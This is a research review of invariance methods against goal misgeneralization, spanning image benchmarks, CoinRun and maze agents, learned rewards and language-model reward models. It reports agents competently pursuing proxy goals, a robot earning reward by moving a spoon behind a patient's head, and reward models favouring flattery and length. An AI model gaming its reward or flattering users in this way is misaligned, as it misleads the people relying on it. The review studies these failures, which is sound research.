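Both quantities lie between 0 and 1. For example, suppose digits are red half the time and green half the time, and colour matches the label in 90% of training images and 10% of test images. Both colours occur in both settings, so the diversity shift is 0. For each colour, the probability of each of the two labels changes by 0.8, so the changes sum to 1.6. Averaging this sum over the colours and halving it gives a correlation shift of 0.8. In real datasets, z is unknown, so Ye and colleagues train a network to tell the two settings apart and use the features it learns in place of z. On a similar dataset, this gave an estimated correlation shift of 0.67.

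Most existing datasets turned out to have mainly one kind of shift. Ye and colleagues then compared ERM with fifteen other methods on four datasets dominated by diversity shift (PACS, Office-Home, Terra Incognita and Camelyon17) and three dominated by correlation shift. Besides Coloured MNIST, the latter were CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, and NICO, a set of photographs of animals and vehicles in different contexts. The accuracies, in percent, were:

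| Dataset | ERM | IRM | V-REx | Best of all sixteen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity shift, average of four | 70.5 | 70.3 | 70.0 | 71.1 |
| Coloured MNIST | 29.9 | 60.2 | 56.3 | 60.2 |
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.3 | 87.5 |
| NICO | 72.1 | 73.3 | 71.5 | 74.3 |

No method beat ERM on both kinds of shift. By the paper's scoring, V-REx and one other method beat ERM on correlation shift, but only because of their results on Coloured MNIST. On CelebA and NICO, no method was ahead by a large margin.

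The CelebA result seems the most informative in the table, but that depends on whether CelebA's distribution shift resembles the kind that matters for goal misgeneralization.

Ye and colleagues used labelled data from the test domain to choose the settings for CelebA, because they considered training-domain validation improper under correlation shift. IRM therefore had the same advantage on CelebA that it needed on Coloured MNIST, but it still scored lower than ERM.

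### When do the methods help?

Unlike the realistic datasets, Coloured MNIST has a single, obvious spurious feature whose link to the label changes a great deal. *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* argues that this is the favourable case for removing spurious features, and that the subtle, high-dimensional shifts typical of DomainBed can weaken the conditions that make removal feasible. In the paper's own version of Coloured MNIST, scores also depended on the size of the dataset. With 500 training images, IRM scored 72.0% in the new domain and ERM 69.0%, while a network trained on grey images scored 82.0%. With 2,000 images, the three scores were 91.0%, 90.0% and 93.0%. More data of the same kind brought ERM close to the grey-image network, which was possible only because the training images included exceptions to the colour rule.

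Benchmarks also differ in what changes between domains. Under *covariate shift*, the mix of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same, while under *posterior drift* that relation changes too. *Domain Generalization: A Tale of Two ERMs* argues that researchers have found ERM hard to beat mainly on datasets with covariate shift. To improve on ERM under posterior drift, it proposes adding information about the domain to each input and then training as usual. This is nearly the opposite of invariance, which tries to make the domain irrelevant. Adding domain information makes sense for a hospital where pneumonia really is more common, but it would be little use against a proxy that should play no part in the prediction.

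Invariance methods should also have an advantage when labels are noisy, since label noise makes colour a better predictor than shape in Coloured MNIST. *Understanding Domain Generalization* finds that several of these methods resist label noise in theory, but that this resistance brings no clear general gain in practice.

### Why invariance in training may not carry over

A test score doesn't reveal which part of a model failed. Galstyan and colleagues therefore treat the network as a feature extractor with a linear classifier on top, and split its error into four parts. The first is the error on the training domains, which shows whether the model learned the task. They then keep the features fixed and fit a new classifier to labelled data from the unseen domains. Any error above the training error means that the features have lost information needed there. Next, they fit one classifier to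 the training and unseen domains together, and a further rise in error means that no single classifier suits both. The remaining error arises because training didn't find the best classifier for those features.

Their version of Coloured MNIST gives each digit its own colour within a domain and changes the colours between domains, so colour fully identifies the digit only within a single domain. Nearly all the methods, including plain ERM, learned features that looked alike across the training domains but differed in unseen ones, where the error was usually above 80%. The exception was a method that penalises any information about the domain in the features. With the penalty at the right strength, error in the test domain fell to 9%, the same as in training. A penalty can therefore stop a model from relying on a shortcut that always works within each domain, provided that the shortcut differs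 between domains, which it does not in CoinRun.

On Camelyon17, by contrast, the largest part of the better models' error came from features that had lost useful information about the unseen hospital. Features became more similar across hospitals during training, even under ERM, but their similarity did not correlate with the error. Galstyan and colleagues then took a network pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, kept its features fixed, and trained only the classifier. With these features, ERM's error at the test hospital was 7.7%, compared with 28.7% for a network trained from scratch. IRM's error with the same features was 8.1%.

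Galstyan and colleagues conclude that features don't have to be the same across domains for a model to generalize, and that making them the same isn't enough. The second claim is well supported. The comparison on Camelyon17 is harder to interpret, because the two networks differed in architecture and prior training as well as in whether the features could change. They acknowledge that the causal link between invariance and poor features is unclear.

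### Do the benchmarks test spurious correlations?

Defenders of invariance methods can reply that most of these benchmarks barely test what the methods are for. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) make this argument in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* They start from a pattern called *accuracy on the line*, which Baek, Jiang and colleagues, in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, credit to earlier work by Miller and colleagues. If one plots many models' accuracy on familiar data against their accuracy on shifted data, the points on several benchmarks lie close to a rising line, so a model that does better on familiar data nearly always does better on shifted data too.

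A harmful spurious correlation should produce the opposite pattern, in which the models that do best in training transfer worst. In Coloured MNIST, a model that switches from shape to colour gains 10 points of accuracy in the training domains and loses 65 in the test domain. Salaudeen and colleagues derive the conditions under which a shift exposes a model's reliance on spurious features. They show that accuracy on the line disappears when those conditions hold, so a benchmark that displays it does not meet them. Most of the leading datasets they audited do display it. ERM's good scores on such datasets are weak evidence about how it handles spurious correlations, because a model can use every correlation in the training data and still do well on the test.

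Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this work, gives a medical example of what a proper test would include. In one set of lung images, many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis. The audited datasets came from both DomainBed and WILDS. The researchers also found spurious correlations in text, in a collection of public comments on news sites.

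Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz noted part of this in the first version of their paper, in 2020. They wrote that in every DomainBed dataset except Coloured MNIST, the domain changes which images occur but probably doesn't affect their correct labels. Krueger and colleagues didn't expect IRM to improve on ERM in that situation, so a tie on six of the seven datasets is roughly what theory predicted.

Benchmark designers have sometimes treated this property as a strength. *NICO++* (2023) introduced a dataset with more change in the inputs and less change in the relation between input and label than earlier datasets, and presented both as advantages. A benchmark can keep correct labels consistent while varying non-causal correlations, but it has to vary them deliberately. For example, a picture of a cow on sand should always have the label "cow", while the link between sand and camels varies. *On Domain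 Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* similarly concludes that a reliable test needs the non-causal correlations to be reversed or much weaker outside training.

Averages can hide generalization failures caused by spurious correlations. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched the test sets of widely used benchmarks for groups of examples on which models with better ordinary accuracy transfer worse. They found such groups, some containing more than half of the test set. A search like this could turn up some groups by chance, but they report that the groups are coherent in meaning rather than arbitrary collections of images.

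The reply is a valid criticism of the benchmarks, but it doesn't show that invariance methods work, and the few suitable tests give them little support. CelebA and NICO have mainly correlation shift by Ye and colleagues' measure, and neither IRM nor V-REx clearly beat ERM on them. These are only two datasets, so the methods might still do better on a wider set of well-designed tests.

In a small experiment in *Target Conditioned Representation Independence*, adding a fourth domain to the usual three in Coloured MNIST helped only if the new domain contradicted the colour shortcut. When colour agreed with the label 70% of the time in the added domain, standard methods still did far worse in the domain where the link between colour and label is reversed than in the others. When the added domain also reversed the link, though less strongly, the worst score came much closer to the rest.

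### Pretrained models and newer results

Since DomainBed, the largest gains on these benchmarks have come with stronger pretraining, the general training a network receives before it is adapted to the task. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspected that among networks pretrained on ImageNet, accuracy in new domains depends mainly on accuracy on ImageNet itself. Recent methods start from models pretrained on images from across the web, and benchmark scores have risen sharply. *Is Large-scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* points out that it is unclear whether the methods for adapting these models have improved or the pretraining accounts for the gains.

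Pretraining also means that a test domain may not be unseen. Web pretraining data probably includes many sketches and cartoons, so testing a network pretrained on it with sketches no longer measures generalization to a new domain. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* addresses this by filtering a web-scale collection into training sets that exclude the styles of the test images. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, argue that even ordinary ImageNet pretraining, which uses labels, leaks information about the test data. They recommend pretraining without labels or training from scratch, and testing on several domains instead of one.

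This kind of leak may be welcome in practice, because a model that has already trained on cartoons will handle them. But the benefit comes from more varied training data, so it isn't evidence that an invariance penalty helps.

The newest results include one large gain on spurious correlations, from a method given extra information in the form of a very small amount of unlabelled data from the new domain. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) trains the model to do well across a range of plausible versions of that domain. It reports improvements over ERM of 38.9% on Waterbirds, where the background is a misleading cue to the type of bird, 49.5% on CelebA and 6.6% on Coloured MNIST. Most of the older methods in the comparison did poorly, and some did worse than ERM. Several of the older methods try to make inputs from different domains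 look alike, but they often match the background or the colour instead of the feature that matters.

*Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* extends DomainBed's approach of comparing methods under equal conditions to models that combine several types of input. It compares nine methods across six datasets, using a common procedure for choosing settings.

### What the benchmarks imply for agents

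DomainBed tests only image classifiers, and most of its shifts cause errors that are more like capability failures than goal misgeneralization. A network that can't recognize a dog in a sketch is like a CoinRun agent whose view is corrupted by a change of contrast, because neither is competently pursuing the wrong target. Ties between ERM and invariance methods on PACS or DomainNet are therefore weak evidence about whether invariance methods would help an agent that runs past the coin. DomainBed's tests of correlation shift are closer to that case, but their training data, unlike CoinRun's, contains exceptions to the shortcut.

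The difficulty of choosing settings, by contrast, applies fully to agents. Suppose a designer trains several CoinRun agents with different values of λ and wants to keep the one that seeks the coin. Held-back levels from the same generator can't identify it, because an agent that runs to the end collects just as much reward on them. The designer needs some levels with the coin elsewhere, but anyone who has such levels, with correct rewards, can also train on them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz similarly remark that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of cartoons. An invariance method would have to achieve more with those few levels than ordinary training does, and the image benchmarks give little reason to expect this.

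## Have invariance methods been tested on agents and learned rewards?

Researchers have tried invariance methods on agents and on learned rewards, but nobody seems to have tested them directly on goal misgeneralization. A limited search, mainly for IRM on CoinRun, found no experiment that trains an agent with IRM, V-REx or a similar method and then tests whether it still seeks the coin when the coin moves. Tests may exist in other environments, such as the cheese maze or the keys and chests. *CoinRun* (2023) evaluates a remedy on CoinRun, but its agent keeps learning from unrewarded test levels instead of training with an invariance penalty.

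The closest test is in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020), which applies a method called the AND-mask to CoinRun. Ordinary training adjusts each weight in a network by the average of the gradients, the adjustments that would reduce the error in each domain. The AND-mask adjusts a weight only if enough domains agree on the direction:

> Adjust a weight only if |Σₑ sign(gₑ)| ≥ τ·d.

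Here gₑ is the gradient for that weight in domain e, d is the number of domains, and τ is a threshold between 0 and 1. At τ = 1, the gradients from all the domains must agree.

The experiment trained networks to copy the actions of an expert that had learned CoinRun by ordinary reinforcement learning. The training data covered 1,000 game states from each of 64 levels, with each level as a domain. On 2,000 test levels, the best copies trained with the AND-mask matched the expert more closely than the best ones trained without it. The paper reports no levels with a moved coin, so this is evidence about the copies' skill, not their goals. Given what Langosco and colleagues found, the expert was probably running to the end of the level rather than to the coin, and a perfect copy would have the same proxy goal.

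The same paper includes an artificial classification task that is more relevant to goals. Its shortcut takes a different form in each domain, but a simple rule based on these forms classifies all the pooled training data perfectly. The intended feature works the same way in every domain but requires a complicated spiral boundary. Of the methods tested, which included IRM, only the AND-mask reached perfect accuracy on test data with random shortcuts. An invariance method can therefore sometimes overcome a shortcut that fits the training data perfectly, because the mask changes how the network learns and not just how a finished solution is scored. However, the shortcut differed between domains, as it did in Galstyan and colleagues' experiment with coloured digits. In the original CoinRun levels, the shortcut of running right is the same in every level, so the mask would not block the gradients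 towards it.

### What invariance means when the agent chooses its own data

A classifier's predictions don't affect its training data, but an agent's actions decide what it sees next. Sonar, Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Invariant Policy Optimization*, adapt IRM to this case by replacing the error in each domain with the reward the agent earns there. Φ is again the representation, and a rule π on top of it chooses the actions:

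> Maximize Σ_d R_d(π∘Φ) over Φ and π, such that no other rule on top of Φ earns more than π in any training domain d.

R_d is an average over episodes that the policy itself produces, so changing the policy changes the data as well as the score. Suppose a CoinRun agent already runs to the right, and a few levels have the coin elsewhere. In those levels, the agent gets no reward for reaching the end, and unless it bumps into the coin, its episodes contain no evidence of what would have earned reward. A penalty computed from these episodes could therefore discourage the proxy goal without indicating the intended one.

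An agent also needs more features than those that determine its immediate reward. *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (Zhang, Lyle et al., 2020) gives the example of CartPole, in which an agent balances a pole on a moving cart. The cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the current reward, but predicting future reward also requires their velocities. An invariant representation therefore has to keep the causes of the reward and the variables that affect those causes at later time steps.

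Both papers restrict how domains may differ. Zhang and colleagues assume that the differences don't affect reward, and Sonar and colleagues assume that they don't change which actions are best. These assumptions suit changes in appearance, such as a new camera angle. Moving a coin changes where the reward is and therefore the best route, although the rule "touch the coin" stays the same.

### Experiments on policies

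Zhang and colleagues' method learns to predict the next state and the reward while removing information about the domain from the features. They tested it on a version of CartPole in which the agent must first swing the pole up. They added copies of the true state to the observations, multiplied by 1 in one training domain, by 2 in the other and by 3 in the test. They added noise to the true state but not to the copies, which made the copies more reliable in training. The method transferred to the test domain much better than ordinary training on both domains, and better than IRM applied to the critic. In a separate test of predicting a simulated robot's movements against new background colours, they found IRM "very brittle to tune".

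Sonar and colleagues give each domain its own policy, let the agent act on the average of these policies, and update them in turn. Their clearest result comes from a linear control problem whose observations include 1,000 extra numbers that mix the state variables differently in each domain. With two training domains, the cost in a new domain (lower is better) was 97.7 for ordinary training and 78.8 for the invariant policy. With ten, the costs were 68.8 and 43.2, while a controller that saw only the true state would have had a cost of 32.1. But with five domains and 100 extra numbers, adding a layer to the ordinary policy gave a cost of 36.3, better than the 38.5 from the best version of their method.

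Their other results are weaker. In a small grid world, an agent had to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. The keys were red or green in training and grey in the test. Average reward with grey keys was 0.85 for the invariant policy and 0.80 for ordinary training, but ordinary training varied so much across its ten runs that the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Colour was not a proxy for the goal in this task, because both kinds of key opened the door equally well.

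A simulated robot also learned to open doors whose hinges had almost no friction. On much stiffer hinges, the invariant policy succeeded 81.0% of the time and the ordinary one 78.2%, a difference well within the variation between runs. Their technique differed more clearly, because the invariant policy hooked the handle properly in all five runs, while the ordinary one used the outside of the hook in three of five, which works less reliably on stiff doors. Both policies pursued the goal of opening the door, so they differed in capability.

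Sonar and colleagues mention that V-REx improved agents in a similar setting, where observations included noisy copies of the true state.

### Imitation and causal confusion

An agent that learns by copying an expert can face a distribution shift even if nothing in the environment changes. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a network that learns to drive from images that include the dashboard. A dashboard light comes on whenever the driver brakes, so the network learns to brake when the light is on. This rule predicts the expert's actions very well. But once the network is driving, the light comes on only when the network itself brakes, so nothing prompts it to start braking.

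"Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" reproduced the problem in two control tasks and three Atari games by adding the expert's previous action to the observations. In Pong, the network with this extra information predicted the expert's moves better on held-out data but played worse. The paper also cites a driving experiment in which a network given the car's past positions predicted the expert better but averaged 6.5 collisions, against 3.4 for a network without them.

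Their remedy trains one network to act under every possible assumption about which inputs matter, by hiding random subsets of the inputs during training. The learner then either tries different subsets in the environment and favours those that earn more reward, or asks the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. On a hopping robot, the reward-based version nearly matched an agent without the distracting input after tens of episodes. The method is closer to hypothesis diversification with disambiguation than to an invariance method, because the extra information comes from rewards or an expert rather than from domains.

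*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) objects that these environments are simplified, with the distractor added by hand. Its own method needs no further interaction with the environment but assumes that the previous action is the distractor. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people look while performing the task. *Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) uses IRM itself, combining IRMv1 with four imitation algorithms by replacing the classifier's error in each domain with an imitation error.

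*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) observes that earlier work treats causal confusion as a cause of complete failure to learn goal-directed behaviour, but that causal confusion can also produce agents with the wrong goal. A car that never brakes is an example of complete failure.

### Learned rewards

A learned reward function is a more natural target for an invariance method, because it is a predictor and represents the goal explicitly. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) point out in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* that work on goal misgeneralization assumes the true reward is available throughout training, as it is in CoinRun. If a system has to learn the reward from people's choices, the learned function can itself reward the proxy, in which case an agent that maximizes that function perfectly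 will still pursue the wrong goal.

Tien and colleagues trained reward functions for three simulated robot tasks on 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts, generated from a known true reward. They then trained one agent on the learned reward and another on the true one:

| Task | Accuracy of learned reward on new comparisons | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
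| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

In all three tasks, the agent trained on the learned reward scored higher on it than the agent that did the task properly. Of these experiments, this one comes closest to a failure of goals, because the agents competently maximized the wrong thing. For example, the feeding robot's learned reward used the signed distance between spoon and mouth instead of the absolute distance. Nearly all the training attempts approached the mouth from the front, where the two agree. The robot earned extra reward by moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

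The experiments diagnose the problem and don't test an invariance penalty, but they suggest a difficulty for one. Removing irrelevant inputs greatly improved the reaching robot, whose learned reward was slightly correlated with spinning fast. It didn't help the feeding robot, because that robot's reward function misused a relevant input, the distance to the mouth. A method that only decides which inputs to keep would miss this kind of proxy.

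Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann (2024), in *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations*, do apply the IRM penalty to rewards. They use inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from demonstrations, and treat each expert as a domain. For the simplest version of their method, the penalty for expert e is:

> ‖ average features in expert e's demonstrations − average features of the behaviour that the learned reward favours ‖²

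If the experts take different routes to the same place, a single behaviour can match all of them on features that describe the destination but not the route, so the penalty pushes the reward towards destination features.

They then learned rewards for simulated robots from ten demonstrations per task, and used each learned reward to train a new policy after changing the robot's body mass. With one of the three learning algorithms they tried, the new policies earned these amounts of true reward:

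| Robot | No penalty | Smoothness penalty | Invariance penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | −3 | 3,388 | 4,163 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 | 3,335 |
| Cheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 | 4,478 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 | 5,108 |

The smoothness penalty stops the reward from changing too sharply and uses no information about which expert produced which demonstration. It accounts for most of the gain on three of the robots, so the benefit there may come largely from having some penalty. Ovinnikov and colleagues also chose λ separately for each robot based on which values performed best. They name this dependence on tuning λ as the method's main limitation, which is the same difficulty that DomainBed exposed.

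### Reward models for language models

Developers often train language models with a *reward model*, a network trained on people's choices between pairs of answers to score new ones. Reward models tend to learn proxies such as length or flattery. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) links this to causal confusion and notes that combining several reward models reduces but does not eliminate the problem.

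*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty similar in spirit to V-REx. The designer names a spurious factor, such as length, and groups the answers by it. The penalty then makes the distribution of rewards similar across groups. The groups serve as domains, but the designer can create them only for a proxy they already suspect.

In their test on flattery, the phrase "Yes, you are right." opened the preferred answer in 80% of training pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a language model on the resulting reward, sampled 50 answers to each question, and measured how often all 50 contained the phrase. With an ordinary reward model, this happened for 92.7% of questions. The figure was 62.6% with a penalty applied to all answers together, and 19.8% with a penalty applied separately to preferred and rejected answers.

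The separate version may have done better because the first version penalizes even a reward function that ignores the phrase. Suppose the reward is 1 for every preferred answer and 0 for every rejected one. Answers with the phrase then average 0.8 and answers without it average 0.2, so the first version penalizes the function. Among preferred answers alone, the average is 1 with or without the phrase, so the separate version does not.

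The result is large, but the training data had many exceptions to the correlation. The users in this dataset also suggest the correct answer, so the test measures a verbal habit rather than a willingness to endorse mistakes. In a second experiment, which came closer to a complete correlation, Wang and colleagues filtered sets of reviews so that every positive review mentioned one chosen concept, such as food. On restaurant reviews, both versions of the penalty raised accuracy from 59–79% to at least 94%. On film reviews, the separate version cut average accuracy from about 74% to about 59%, while the other version raised it to 88%. The designer therefore has to choose the right version of the penalty as well as the right factor.

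In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train a reward model without having to name the proxy. They ask a language model which qualities should matter, such as factual accuracy, and have it rewrite answers to make one quality better or worse. They also pair answers with an unrelated question and label the pair a tie, which teaches the reward model to ignore differences in style when neither answer is relevant. On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models prefer the better answer, this raised accuracy from 81.2% to 87.8% for one model. When the reward model had to pick the best of 32 answers, a judge preferred its choice in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's choice in 22%.

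The method is a form of training diversity, because it creates new training pairs in which the proxies no longer track the intended qualities. It has no domains and no invariance penalty across them. It depends on the language model correctly identifying which qualities matter and changing little else in its rewrites. Srivastava and colleagues didn't train a language model against the improved reward. Such training would put much more optimization pressure on any remaining proxy than choosing among 32 answers does.

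*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) strengthens the intended signal instead of suppressing proxies. Its method tries to reconstruct the question from the answer and uses the result to measure how well the answer addresses the question. This raised a nine-billion-parameter model's accuracy on RewardBench by 3.6%. The method should help against proxies unrelated to the question, but it may not help against flattery, because a flattering answer can still be on topic.

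### The missing experiment

None of these experiments combines a proxy goal, domains in which its link to reward varies, and an agent that stays competent while pursuing it:

| Work | Link between distractor and reward or label in training | Source of domains | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (CoinRun) | Probably complete, but not tested | One per level | Capability |
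| Zhang and colleagues | Exact within a domain, with a different scale in each | Set by the experimenters | Capability |
| Sonar and colleagues | None for key colour; exact within a domain for the control problem | Set by the experimenters | Capability |
| de Haan and colleagues | Partial | None | Mostly capability |
| Tien and colleagues | Partial | None | Goal |
| Ovinnikov and colleagues | Partial | Identity of the expert | Unclear |
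| Wang and colleagues | Partial for flattery; no positive reviews without the concept | Groups by a named factor | Goal, in the reward model |
| Srivastava and colleagues | Partial | None | Goal, in the reward model |

The missing experiment could build on Langosco and colleagues, who trained a series of CoinRun agents with the coin placed randomly in different shares of the training levels. It would split the levels into two domains, one with the coin always at the end and the other with the coin elsewhere in some levels, and compare an invariance method with ordinary training on the same levels. The total share of levels with a moved coin should go well below 2%, since ordinary training already does well at 2%.

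A useful control would sort the same levels into domains at random, leaving almost no differences between domains for the invariance penalty to act on. If the method helped just as much, the gain would come from regularization in general, as it may have for some of Ovinnikov and colleagues' robots. The method should also be compared with ordinary training that repeats the levels from the second domain more often, which uses the same domain labels and is much simpler.

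The experiment should also vary the noise in the reward, since IRM's success on Coloured MNIST depended on noisy labels. The experimenters would have to fix a rule for choosing λ before looking at the test levels. On those levels, they should count separately how often the agent dies and how often it reaches the end without taking the coin. They would also need to try the penalty on both the policy and the critic. In Langosco and colleagues' agent, the two had learned different proxies, so correcting one might leave the other unchanged.

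## How much training diversity removes the known failures?

In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in a small share of training levels removes much of the failure. Langosco and colleagues trained agents with different shares of these levels, then tested them all on levels with randomly placed coins. Agents trained with a 2% share ran past the coin far less often than agents trained with the coin always at the end, and larger shares helped further. The standard training set in these experiments has 100,000 levels, so 2% is about 2,000 levels.

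Langosco and colleagues counted two kinds of failure separately. They counted a capability failure if an agent died or got stuck, and goal misgeneralization if it reached the end without the coin. They measured the first on levels like those in training and the second on levels with randomly placed coins. Because a random coin sometimes lies directly in the agent's path, even an agent that ignores coins will sometimes get one by accident. They therefore worked out how often this would happen if the agent couldn't see the coin. This "invisible coin" baseline gives the failure rate of an agent that ignores the coin.

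Even the agents trained with every coin at the end failed less often than the baseline, so the coin evidently influenced their behavior even without training levels that contradicted the proxy goal. This may partly explain why so few exceptions were enough.

### Variety in layout and variety in coin position

Varying the layouts of the original training levels did not separate the two goals, because running right and fetching the coin earned the same reward in every level. A million more layouts of this kind would not have separated them either.

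Random coin placement creates situations that distinguish the two goals, but the distance between the goals in those situations also matters, as a second experiment by Langosco and colleagues shows. They trained a mouse to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the upper right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner even if the cheese was elsewhere. They then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around the corner, and enlarged the region step by step from size 1 to size 16. The mouse got better at finding cheese in the rest of the maze as the region grew, but it kept relying on location until the region was quite large.

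The share of distinguishing levels alone doesn't explain this. If the cheese is equally likely to be on any square of a four-by-four region, it is away from the corner in 15 levels out of 16. But a mouse can do well on all of them by heading for the upper right and looking for cheese when it gets there. Training then rules out "go to the corner" but not this slightly better proxy, which fails only when the cheese is far away. In CoinRun, the randomly placed coins could be anywhere the agent could reach, so randomizing 2% of levels covered the whole range of positions. Range can matter less in other environments, since the DeepMind team that repeated the CoinRun experiment found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough.

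### Two per cent is not a general threshold

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured how many distinguishing levels ordinary training needs in three other environments. All three are mazes on a grid of 13 by 13 squares, modelled on earlier ones by Langosco and colleagues:

- In *cheese in the corner*, the mouse earns reward for reaching the cheese, which is usually in the top left corner. The proxy goal is to reach the corner.
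- In *cheese on a dish*, the cheese usually lies on a dish, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish. Touching the dish ends the episode, so a mouse that goes to an empty dish gets nothing.
- *Keys and chests* is a version of the earlier task in which only opening chests earns reward. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, while the distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The proxy goal gives keys a value of their own.

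*Domain randomization*, the ordinary method, draws fresh levels from a fixed mixture in every round of training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the share of distinguishing levels from 0.001% to 10% and tested the agents on distinguishing levels alone. Domain randomization failed until the share reached about 1% in the cheese-on-a-dish environment and about 10% in cheese-in-the-corner and keys-and-chests. Below those thresholds, the agents still did well on the usual levels and scored highly on the proxy goal in distinguishing levels, so they had kept their skills but were using them for the wrong goal.

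The share that worked in CoinRun would therefore have been too small in two of these three environments, and nobody has established why. Chance encounters may be one factor. A CoinRun agent that runs right passes through most of the level and sometimes hits a coin on the way, which gives it a reward to learn from, while a mouse heading for a corner covers less of its maze. The standards for success also differ slightly, because the 2% result in CoinRun greatly reduced the failure but did not eliminate it.

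The threshold can also shift within a single environment. The mouse's view consists of layers of true-or-false squares, each layer marking where one kind of object is. In the main experiments, Abdel Sadek and colleagues made the dish more conspicuous by repeating it in six layers while showing the cheese in only one. When they showed the dish in one layer too, domain randomization was fairly robust even with few distinguishing levels, but extra layers made it much more likely to fail. A designer therefore can't tell from the share of distinguishing levels alone whether it is large enough, because that also depends on which goal is easier for the network to learn.

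### What ordinary training tolerates

Two theorems by Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why rare exceptions can fail to correct an agent, and what kind of training would avoid this weakness. Both use *regret*, which is how much less reward a policy earns in a situation than the best possible policy would. As before, rewards run from 0 to 1, α is the share of distinguishing levels in training, and ε is how far short of the best score training may stop. Let β be the share of distinguishing levels when the agent is in use, and let C be an amount of reward that a policy perfectly pursuing the proxy goal can lose in each of them.

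> **Theorem 1.** If α ≤ ε, some policy is within ε of the best average reward in training, but in use it pursues the proxy goal perfectly and loses more than βC of the intended reward.
>
> **Theorem 2.** If a policy's largest regret over all possible mixtures of levels is within ε of the smallest achievable, it loses at most ε in use, for any α and β.

Suppose 1% of training levels are distinguishing, training stops within 0.02 of the best score, and an agent pursuing the proxy goal loses 0.8 in each distinguishing level. Its average loss in training is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008. This is within the tolerance, so ordinary training can stop while the agent still pursues the proxy goal. If every level in deployment is distinguishing, the same agent loses an average of 0.8.

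Raising the share to 5% would increase the agent's training loss to 0.04, which is too high for training to stop there. But training could still stop at an agent that pursues the proxy in half of the distinguishing levels, because its loss would be exactly 0.02.

The second theorem concerns *minimax regret*, a training objective that scores a policy on the mixture of levels where it does worst, as chosen by an adversary. Against the proxy-seeking agent, the adversary would choose only distinguishing levels. The agent's regret would then be 0.8, which is far from acceptable. A policy can see which level it is in, so a single policy can be optimal in all of them, and the smallest achievable worst-case regret is zero. With a tolerance of 0.02, an acceptable policy therefore has a regret of at most 0.02 in every level, and so in every mixture. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse,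 that any policy within ε of the best on every mixture meets the minimax-regret standard.

Theorem 1 shows only that this failure is possible. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a related result, that when no training levels distinguish between two goals, training may produce an agent that pursues the wrong one in other environments.

The guarantee in Theorem 2 rests on a demanding assumption that the adversary can search every level the agent might meet and find the worst one. If the adversary can fall short of the true worst case by up to 0.05, the cap on the loss rises by the same amount, from 0.02 to 0.07.

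The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything that matters. If two levels look identical but the reward is behind the left door in one and the right door in the other, the agent can only guess, so its worst-case regret is at least 0.5. The minimax-regret objective then provides no incentive to reduce regret below 0.5 in any other level, and the cap on regret in levels the agent could have solved perfectly rises to 0.52. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that refining the objective so that it also reduces regret in the remaining levels could solve this problem.

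When Abdel Sadek and colleagues had the adversary choose the levels with the lowest reward, it often chose mazes in which walls cut the mouse off from the cheese. For most training mixtures in the cheese-in-the-corner environment, around 80% of its levels were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of the usual training levels. The agents failed to learn even the usual task. Choosing levels by regret avoids this problem because an unsolvable level has zero regret, since no policy could do better there.

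### Longer training

Training for longer should reduce the tolerance ε, so that rarer exceptions begin to affect what the agent learns. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in the cheese-on-a-dish environment. When 0.1% of training levels were distinguishing, agents trained with domain randomization still misgeneralized after the usual 200 million steps, but gradually stopped with more training. The smaller the share of distinguishing levels, the less extra training helped. Even 1.5 billion steps didn't match what most of the adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

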